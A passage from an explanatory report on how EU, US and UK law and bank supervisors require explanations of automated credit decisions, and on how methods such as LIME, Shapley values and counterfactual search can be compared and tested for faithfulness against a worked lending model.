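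The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A formula may be the most faithful account of a model, so the Court was requiring intelligibility in addition to faithfulness. It also held that the complexity of the processing does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain, so a company cannot refuse on the ground that its model is a black box.

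For profiling such as CK's, the Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation differs from a US notice, which can list a factor without giving the value that would have changed the decision. It also has a different purpose, since the Court connects it mainly with the right to contest a decision. CK could use it to contest a decision even if the relevant factor were her age, which she cannot change.

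A truthful counterfactual can still conceal an important part of how a decision was made. In one version of the district lender example, the lender applies its higher bar when at least two of an applicant's district, bank branch and old school are in the south. An applicant with three southern entries asks why it refused her. The lender could truthfully reply that she would have been approved with a better repayment record, and that a northern address alone would have made no difference. She would not learn from this that southerners face a higher bar. The reply would probably fall short of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the higher bar is one of the principles the lender actually applied. The Court offered variation in the data as a way to explain the procedure, and a lender cannot satisfy the duty by choosing only the variations that suit it.

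The judgment thus requires a faithful explanation, but it does not give CK the means to check that the one she receives is faithful. The Austrian court had asked whether she must be given enough information to verify that the explanation matched the real decision. The CJEU answered by stating what the company must explain, and it did not adopt the expert's list. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the good score it had reported and the result of the actual profiling. A recipient who finds such a contradiction can pursue it, but a false explanation that is consistent would contain no contradiction for her to find.

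### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument, because the law generally denied people access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. Trade secrets and other people's data can limit what a company must disclose, but they cannot justify refusing to provide any information at all.

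The company must give the information it says is protected to the data protection authority or to a court, which then weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the applicant may see. Although the Court did not emphasise this, an official who has the formula and other people's scores can also run the kind of check that the Austrian expert had in mind, without publishing either. Whether the official does so will depend on the authority's expertise and resources.

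US credit law conflicts less with trade secrecy because it requires lenders to disclose less. A notice that lists "debts" and "length of employment" reveals two inputs but none of the model's weights. The official interpretation contains no exemption for trade secrets, and such an exemption would be hard to reconcile with the interpretation's rule against leaving out principal reasons.

### Decisions without a person

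A company can also break the GDPR by letting a system make decisions alone, even if it explains the system well. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and the authority found that it also permanently closed accounts when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

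According to the French authority CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), these deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human had intervened at all. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the deactivations. Uber has appealed. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivation. Uber describes the suspensions for suspected fraud as usually brief.

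The dispute here was over whether a person had taken part in the decision, so the authority did not have to establish why the system flagged any particular driver. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises companies that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to satisfy the law, and that a reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from them. A reviewer who knows only the score has little basis for disagreeing with it, so Article 22 indirectly creates a need for explanations inside the company.

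### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output.

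These articles presuppose that somebody can interpret the output correctly, but neither sets a standard for how faithfully explanation tools must describe the model. A bank could buy a model with an attribution tool, and its staff could read the attributions exactly as the instructions direct, yet the attributions could misdescribe the model. The provider could hardly claim that such a tool enables correct interpretation, but a regulator would have to prove the fault with a test, and the articles do not specify one.

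If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly and adversely affects someone, Article 86 lets them ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank could truthfully describe the system's role without knowing what drove the score, but it would have more difficulty explaining the main elements of the decision if the score was the only one. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so many refused borrowers may have to rely on the GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* instead.

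The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of that year, postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, so the delay to those articles does not by itself determine when a refused applicant can invoke Article 86. The GDPR duties apply in the meantime.

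### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in fields such as lending, employment, housing and insurance. A business that uses such a system must tell people beforehand. If the outcome is adverse, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and provide a simple way to request more information. The information the person can request includes the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used.

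None of these items is a reason for the outcome. The bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that a named system scored her using data from her form and a credit bureau, regardless of how the model used that data. The statute requires more when she requests a review. The reviewer, a bank employee, must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output and must not default to it. The bank need not give the applicant this information, and she can obtain the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can have factual errors in her data corrected, but the bank need not correct a score or a prediction.

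Colorado does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they withhold information for that reason. Unlike a controller in the EU, a business does not have to submit the secret to a court first. A creditor that already sends an ECOA notice does not have to send a second one if the first also meets Colorado's requirements.

Enforcement is also limited. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, though they keep their rights under other laws, including those against discrimination. If a violation seems curable, the attorney general must normally give the company notice and 60 days to correct it, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. That provision lapses in 2030. Legislators gave the department of law $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a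 full-time post.

The attorney general's draft rules would require much more than the statute does. The National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the August 2026 version required a business to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically, and that a business unable to explain them accurately would not comply. That version would expressly require explanations to be faithful, and it would apply far beyond credit. This requirement may not survive. On 6 October the state issued a revised draft that changed the required contents of the notice, among other things, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The state scheduled a hearing on the revised draft for 26 October. A federal lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also block the act,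 according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026).

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from January 2027. They apply when a system wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending or employment. If a consumer asks, the business must tell her enough about the system's logic for her to understand how it processed her data to produce its output about her. Describing only the system's role would not be enough. The rules do not explicitly require the explanation to be accurate, but a false one would not give her that understanding. Much of a bank's lending data falls outside California's privacy law because a federal financial privacy law covers it, so the rules matter more in employment than in the refused borrower's case.

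The United Kingdom has loosened its rules. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may base automated decisions on its own legitimate interests, whereas the EU still requires a contract, a law or consent. The British law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that the organisation must then provide safeguards, such as information about its automated decisions and a way to contest them that includes human review. The firm doubts that Uber's process would have been lawful even under the UK rules. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but are not bound by it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

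### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors, who worry that a faulty model could cause losses. Their rules on "model risk" often imply a need for explanations without mentioning them. Guidance that US regulators issued in 2011 asked banks to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what its assumptions and limits are. It also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent of the model's developers and have the standing to get it changed. Reviewers can't judge whether a model's assumptions are sound unless they know what it does with its inputs.

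Under the 2011 guidance, regulators accepted more testing as a partial substitute for inspecting a model when the vendor that sold it to a bank kept the model's workings secret. The bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recording how the output changes, and on comparison with other models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, consider what supervisors should do when a model's complexity makes it opaque. They are wary of relying on post hoc explanations, which can be inaccurate or unstable. If a bank uses such a model to calculate the capital it must hold, a supervisor could set the capital floor mentioned earlier and also restrict the model to certain kinds of risk or exposure.

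These fallbacks suit the supervisor's purpose because they limit the damage if the model is wrong for reasons nobody understands. But fallbacks such as a capital floor do not give a refused applicant the reasons for the refusal, and neither Regulation B nor the GDPR lets the bank hold extra capital instead of explaining its decision. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model it cannot lawfully use to refuse applicants.

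### The duties compared

In the table, "express" means that the rule, or an authoritative interpretation of it, requires the explanation to match what the model or the decision-maker actually did.

| Duty | Claim that has to be true | Is faithfulness expressly demanded? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: a creditor gives a refused applicant its principal reasons | These factors counted most in the decision, and no principal reason is missing | Yes, in the official interpretation |
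| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): a controller explains an automated decision to the person concerned | The controller actually applied this procedure and these principles to her data | Yes, as the CJEU reads it |
| GDPR, Article 22: a controller avoids solely automated decisions, or relies on an exception | A person took a real part in the decision, or an exception applies and the required safeguards exist | No; the claim concerns the process |
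| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: a provider makes a high-risk system interpretable and open to oversight | The deployer's staff can interpret the output correctly and override it | No, but correct interpretation implies it |
| AI Act, Article 86: a deployer explains a decision to an affected person on request | The system played this role, and these were the main elements of the decision | No; the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
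| Colorado, SB 26-189: a business informs a person after an adverse outcome | The system played this role and used these types of data | Not in the statute; the draft rules of August 2026 demanded accurate reasons |
| California's rules: a business explains a system's logic to a consumer on request | The system processed her data in this way to produce its output | No, but it is implied |
| UK law: an organisation that relies on legitimate interests informs people and lets them contest decisions | It makes automated decisions of this kind, and a person can review them | No |
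| Model-risk rules: a bank documents and validates its models for its supervisor | Independent reviewers understand how the model works and where it may fail | No, but it is implied |

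## Producing an explanation of one decision

A bank that must give a refused applicant accurate reasons can obtain them in two ways. It can score her with an inherently interpretable model and read the reasons from it, or it can score her with a black-box model and produce a post hoc explanation.

### What an interpretable model costs

Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She calls it a myth that these models must predict less accurately than complex ones, particularly on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes, debts and late payments. She reports that on such data, neural networks and other complex methods often do little better than rule lists or logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does.

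She also thinks that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of being able to interpret a model. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of which dated back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse, meaning they used few features.

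A readable model also makes it easier to take account of facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job will struggle to allow for it if he can't tell how the score depends on income. Long forms also cause errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

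Some results from credit data fit Rudin's claim, though they are weak evidence. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of model on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Logistic regression classified 74% of the test cases correctly, compared with 75% for a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), 70% for a neural network and 69% for boosted trees (trees added one after another to reduce the remaining error). The test set contained only 200 applicants, so the random forest's lead over logistic regression came to about two people. Complex models also often need more data than this to show an advantage.

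*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compares two neural networks using data on 50,000 simulated credit-card customers. One was an ordinary network, and the other was constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. On new cases, the constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time, against 78.7% for the ordinary one, so the constraint did not worsen the ranking here. But the constrained network still had three layers that nobody could read directly, so the experiment does not show that a fully interpretable model would perform as well.

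In reply, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that complex models can predict better, and that overly strict demands for explanations could hold back useful innovation. The better predictions may come partly from how these models combine features. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that a conventional scorecard treats using 85% of one's available credit the same way in a clean fifteen-year record as in a two-year record with recent missed payments. Boosted trees can treat the two cases differently. Even a small gain may matter to a large lender, since one percentage point of a million applications is 10,000 decisions.

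The bank can settle the matter only by fitting both kinds of model to its own data. Rudin accepts black-box models as a benchmark for this purpose, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from insurance supervisors that suggests using complex models to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. If boosted trees show that heavy use of credit matters mainly for people with short credit histories, the bank can add a line for that combination to its scorecard. Leonelli objects that institutions that build on language models no longer have the choice Rudin describes, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. This does limit Rudin's advice, but it hardly affects a lender that scores twenty entries on a form.

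An interpretable model doesn't settle which reasons to give the applicant. If a scorecard assigns points to a combination of two features, someone must decide how to divide those points between them. Nair and colleagues note that the problem is easy when features simply add up, but no longer easy once the model contains even one interaction.

### A small lending model

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which the bank's reasons depend on how it divides such a combination. The example has four factors: a short credit history, high utilisation (the share of her available credit that the applicant uses), delinquency (missed payments) and inquiries (recent requests from lenders to see her credit record).

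The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that she will default. Measured from an approved reference, delinquency raises the score by 3 and inquiries raise it by 2.5, whatever the other factors are. A short history and high utilisation raise it by 4, but only when they occur together. If H, U, D and I equal 1 when the applicant has the unfavourable value and 0 when she has the reference's value, then:

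score above the reference = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I

The applicant has all four unfavourable values, so her score is 9.5 above the reference. Correcting only her history or only her utilisation would lower the score by 4, because either change would remove the combination. Correcting only delinquency would lower it by 3, and correcting only inquiries by 2.5.

Anyone can read this model, so it needs no post hoc explanation. That makes it useful for checking what post hoc methods do. Suppose the bank's notice will list two reasons.

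### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, in 2016. The method approximates the model near one case with a simple formula:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record and run the model on each.
2. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
3. Fit a simple model to the outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.

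The simple model is usually a weighted sum of the features, g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₖzₖ. If f is the model that needs explaining, zᵢ is one of the copies and w(zᵢ) is its weight, LIME chooses the b's that minimise

Σᵢ w(zᵢ) × (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²

and these b's are the explanation. Each one is a claim about how much the score changes when one feature changes by one unit, for records similar to the applicant's. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, accordingly class LIME with methods based on the gradient, which is the model's slope at a point. When the model is itself a weighted sum, LIME recovers its weights.

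For other models, the answer depends on how the user chooses to alter the record, how many copies they make and how quickly they let the weights fall with distance. The small lending model shows how much the weighting can matter. Each copy either keeps the applicant's value or takes the reference's value for each of the four factors, so there are 16 possible copies. If all 16 count equally, the best-fitting b's are 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If only the original and the four copies with a single change count, the b's are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The bank would list delinquency and inquiries under the first weighting, but history and utilisation under the second.

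The second set is exact for cases very similar to the applicant's but inaccurate for less similar ones. It implies that changing all four factors would lower her score by 13.5, when the true difference from the reference is 9.5. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal notices for this reason. A notice has to explain the difference between a refused applicant and an approved one, and a formula that fits well near the refused applicant may fit badly near the approved one.

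### Shapley values

In 1953 Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to learned models in 2017 under the name SHAP. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, use a version called Baseline Shapley for refusals. It starts from the reference's record, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, and notes how much the score changes at each switch. A factor's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the switches could happen:

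φₖ = Σ over S of ( |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ) × ( v(S with k) − v(S) )

K is the number of factors, and S runs over every set of factors that does not include factor k. The term v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

Four factors can switch in 24 orders. In 12 of them, history switches before utilisation, and the score does not change at that step because utilisation is still favourable. In the other 12, utilisation has already switched, so history completes the combination and adds 4. The Shapley value of history is therefore (12 × 0 + 12 × 4) / 24 = 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 for utilisation. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5 in every order. The four values add up to 9.5, the full difference between the applicant's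 score and the reference score.

A notice that lists the two largest values will name delinquency and inquiries. But the applicant could lower the score by 4 by correcting either history or utilisation alone, which is more than she could by correcting either listed factor alone. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the bank had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry.

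If the bank ranked factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, it could overlook factors that matter together. Suppose that the model added 4 if *either* history or utilisation were unfavourable, and both were. Correcting only one would change nothing, so this ranking would give no weight to either, although together they account for 4 of the 9.5. Shapley values would still assign 2 to each. The auditor met the same weakness with the district lender, whose rule needed only two of three southern entries. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of a notice counts against ranking by Shapley values in the first case, but they give no general rule to replace it.

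A Shapley value is thus a factor's share of a score difference under one rule for dividing joint effects. Shapley proved that only his rule satisfies a certain set of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total. Those conditions suit dividing money among players, but none of them requires the shares to show a refused applicant what to correct.

The user also has to decide what it means for a factor to be absent. Baseline Shapley substitutes the values of one reference, while SHAP averages over many records. Günther and colleagues describe two common ways to do this, drawing the missing values either from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features or from everybody. Drawing from everybody can create impossible records. For instance, utilisation is balance divided by credit limit, so replacing only the balance produces a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto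 and Burakov avoid this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block.

Grouping features in this way can change the notice. Nair and colleagues explain the refusal of a simulated applicant with several overdue accounts. When they treat each feature separately, the two largest contributions are 1.85 for the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and 1.71 for the amount overdue. The age of her credit record is third at 1.57. A notice listing the top two would in effect give the same reason twice. When they group the features about missed payments, that group contributes 4.48 and credit age comes second.

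The calculation becomes slow as the number of factors grows, because it requires the score for every combination of factors. Ten factors have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Nair and colleagues consider about twenty factors manageable and recommend grouping them when there are more. Other versions estimate the values from a sample.

Simplified wording can hide these choices from the customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example from insurance supervisors in which a company tells a customer that her driving history had a "40% impact" on her premium. The percentage means little unless she knows what the company compared her with.

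### Counterfactual search

If the bank approves everyone whose predicted risk f is at most τ, a program that searches for a counterfactual explanation looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ τ

where x is the applicant's actual record. Suppose that in the small lending model the bank approves scores up to 6 above the reference. The applicant is at 9.5, so she must lose at least 3.5. Correcting history or utilisation alone would bring her to 5.5 and win approval. Correcting delinquency alone would leave her at 6.5, and correcting inquiries alone would leave her at 7. A search for the fewest changes would therefore return one of the two factors that the Shapley notice leaves out.

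This result depends on the cutoff as well as the model. If the bank approved only scores up to 5, no single correction would be enough. Correcting both history and utilisation would also fail, since it would lower the score by only 4, but correcting delinquency and inquiries would lower it by 5.5 and succeed.

The bank can easily confirm that the change it reports would have reversed the decision. It is harder to verify that no smaller change would have worked, because that depends on how thorough the search was and on what counts as small. A program cannot compare £1,000 less debt with six more months of credit history until somebody decides how to put both on one scale. The user must also decide which features may change. Nair and colleagues suggest restricting the search to those the applicant can influence. In the example, this would favour utilisation, which she can reduce by paying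 off debt, over the length of her credit history, which only increases with time.

A counterfactual can also mislead the applicant about future decisions. Nair and colleagues warn that the boundary between approval and refusal is estimated from data, so a slightly different sample would move it. An applicant who makes exactly the recommended change may be refused again if the bank has retrained its model in the meantime. The bank could recommend a somewhat larger change to leave a margin, but that change would no longer be the smallest.

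Models built from decision trees raise a further problem, because their scores jump at particular input values. Two applicants with almost identical records can receive quite different predicted risks, and Nair and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify this to the one who is refused. Every cutoff separates some people who are nearly alike, but with a smooth model the bank can truthfully tell the refused applicant that her predicted risk was only slightly too high.

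### What one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

Günther and colleagues prove that an auditor often cannot learn how a model treats other people from the explanation of one applicant's decision. They start with all the models an observer considers possible and keep those that match the actual model's output for one case. From these, they keep only the models that would also have the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step reduces the complexity of the set, measured by how well its models could fit random labels.

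Without further assumptions, the popular methods fail this test. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, as are SHAP values if it could be any decision tree. A sufficiently flexible model can match a given explanation at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. Explanations become informative if the observer knows that the model is simple in some respect, for example that its trees are shallow or that its output cannot change abruptly. Some methods also become more informative if the developer guarantees that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

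Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless for audits and regulation unless developers add such guarantees. This is too strong for the refused applicant. She can learn from a true counterfactual what the model would have decided about one other record, and that may be all she wants to know. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats southerners needs many such facts, or a guarantee that connects them.

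### Choosing the reference

Changing the reference can change the reasons even if the applicant, the model and the method stay the same. The first reference in the small lending model had a long history and low utilisation. If the reference is instead an approved person with a short history who is otherwise the same, the reference score does not change, because a short history adds nothing without high utilisation. But the applicant's history now matches the reference's, so its Shapley value is 0 and utilisation receives the full 4. The notice would then list utilisation and delinquency.

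Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a more realistic simulation of credit records. One applicant had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. When they compared her with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When they compared her with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit such as card debt contributed most.

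Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, but they think something like the median would be more reasonable. Their own illustration uses a favourable reference with a predicted default risk of 1.6%. The cutoff is 25%, and one refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. In log-odds, these three values are −4.12, −1.10 and −0.88. The method divides the gap between the reference and the applicant among the features, and about 93% of that gap lies among scores that the bank would have approved. The explanation attributes about 60% of the gap to the age of her credit record, so it mostly accounts for why she is not an excellent customer.

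Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal notice needs a reference close to the cutoff. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, so she needs to learn where she fell short of the standard. One of the CFPB's two example methods also compares her with people at or slightly above the passing score. These are good reasons not to use an ideal customer as the reference. The nearest point on the boundary may also be unsuitable, since Nair and colleagues note that it differs for every applicant, which makes it hard to explain to many customers.

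Two reference groups near the cutoff can still produce different explanations. Sudjianto and Burakov compared one applicant with two groups of people who had passed, and the leading reasons differed. The second group resembled her in delinquency, and a feature on which the applicant and the reference agree cannot contribute to the gap between them. A broad group near the cutoff is better suited to a statement of principal reasons because it does not exclude any feature in advance. The matched group shows how people with a payment record like hers still obtained credit, which may be better advice for someone who cannot undo a missed payment but can pay down a card.

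The bank should also set its rule for choosing references before it sees the case. If the district lender compared refused southerners only with approved southerners, district's contribution would be zero in every explanation.

### When methods disagree

The table collects the results for the small lending model. Every row is a correct calculation, with no error of approximation.

| Calculation | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two largest |
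|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one factor alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | History, utilisation |
| LIME, closest copies only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | History, utilisation |
| LIME, all copies equal | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Shapley, reference with long history | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Shapley, reference with short history | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilisation, delinquency |

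Krishna and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur with real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. These practitioners objected when methods differed on which features were most important, how to order them, or whether a feature counted for or against the result. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

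The researchers then compared six attribution methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), and four gradient-based methods. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which have only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which have twenty features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

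For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the eleven most important words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. That may partly explain why methods disagree, but the table shows that they can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. A bank that sees two conflicting explanations therefore has to work out what each one means before it can conclude that one is false.

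Practitioners seldom do this. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. The participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and the Gradient × Input method only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which tests whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data.

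Fourteen of the participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them resolved these by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was closer to the model. The sample is small, but relying on a familiar tool may be widespread. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which SHAP was one of the two techniques that financial firms used most.

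A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer setting how much they agree. This could help if it produces simpler models, which Günther and colleagues' results suggest are easier to explain. But agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that share an unsuitable reference can give the same misleading reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation also shows that a bank can encounter the problem even if it uses only one method. The bank cannot simply choose the explanation that scores best for faithfulness either, because Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

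## Testing an explanation against the model

An auditor who can run the bank's model can test the explanations given for its decisions. She can detect an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, and she can confirm or refute a specific claim about one decision. Starting with the crudest tests makes sense because an explanation that fails them needs no further study.

### Randomising the model

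Suppose the auditor replaces every number the bank's network has learned with a random one, making the network's scores meaningless. If the explanation still attributes the applicant's rejection to her debts, and to the same degree, it cannot have described what the original network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on explanations of image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for the classifier's answer. They used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a variant, they randomised only one layer. After each step they compared the new map with the original, using the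 rank correlation between pixels and, for the photographs, two measures of visual similarity.

The simplest map is the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient map changed substantially as the network lost what it had learned, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while working back through the network, did not change on any network or dataset. Neither did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps. An engineer could not have used either of these last two methods to tell a working network from a ruined one.

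Adebayo and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a blank one, to the actual image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took account of which pixels counted for the answer and which against, the map's rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. They attribute the visible outline to the multiplication. If most of an image is black, the product will have the shape of whatever is not black, even with a random gradient. They also show that an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

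The same paper describes a second test, which randomises the training data instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The Gradients and GradCAM maps again changed. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. The bank could run this test by shuffling its records of who repaid.

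The bank's letter generator, which never consults the lending model, would fail at once.

Passing the weight test proves much less than failing it. If a method reported every attribution with the wrong sign, its output would change just as much when the weights changed, so it would pass even though it showed the applicant's missed payments as helping her. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights of a new type of image network greatly changed its saliency maps. The paper takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the regions depend on the weights.

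### Planting a known reason

The auditor can learn more from a model whose reasons she already knows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained two networks on the same images, each containing several objects. One network had to name the digit and the other the shape, so a good method had to highlight different objects for each. The methods did so, and their maps for the trained networks looked different from their maps for a random network of the same design.

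Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the weight test on these tasks, so the paper concludes that the test's outcome depends on the data. This is plausible, because if an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both outline it. However, Guided Backpropagation still failed on the original photographs, where its maps stayed the same after the network had lost everything it had learned.

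A bank can test an explanation method by planting a known reason for refusal in a copy of its past lending records. It adds a field for the number of commas in the free-text box and rewrites the outcomes so that applicants who used many commas are recorded as defaulting. It then trains a second model on the altered records and uses the explanation method to explain that model's refusals. Before trusting the result, the bank should vary the comma count on some applications and confirm that the model's score changes, because the model may have learned the altered outcomes through some other field.

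An obvious planted rule is easy to find, so the auditor should plant the sort of rule she is worried about, such as the district lender's higher bar for anyone with at least two southern entries out of three. If all three entries are southern, Shapley values computed with an all-northern reference reveal the rule. Each entry gets a third of the penalty, because each is the second to switch from northern to southern in a third of the orders. With an all-southern reference, every entry gets zero, so the values don't reveal the rule. A pass therefore applies only to the method with the settings tested.

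The auditor should also test the explanation in the form the applicant will receive. In the small lending model, the Shapley values reflect the combination of short history and high utilisation, but the two-reason notice omits it. A method that passes these tests may still fail on the bank's real model, which could combine features in ways the auditor did not think to build into her test models.

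### Small changes to the case

Two applicants with nearly identical records would expect similar explanations. Günther and colleagues define this property, which they call local stability, as follows. An explanation E of a model f is stable around a case if, for any two records x and y within a distance r of it,

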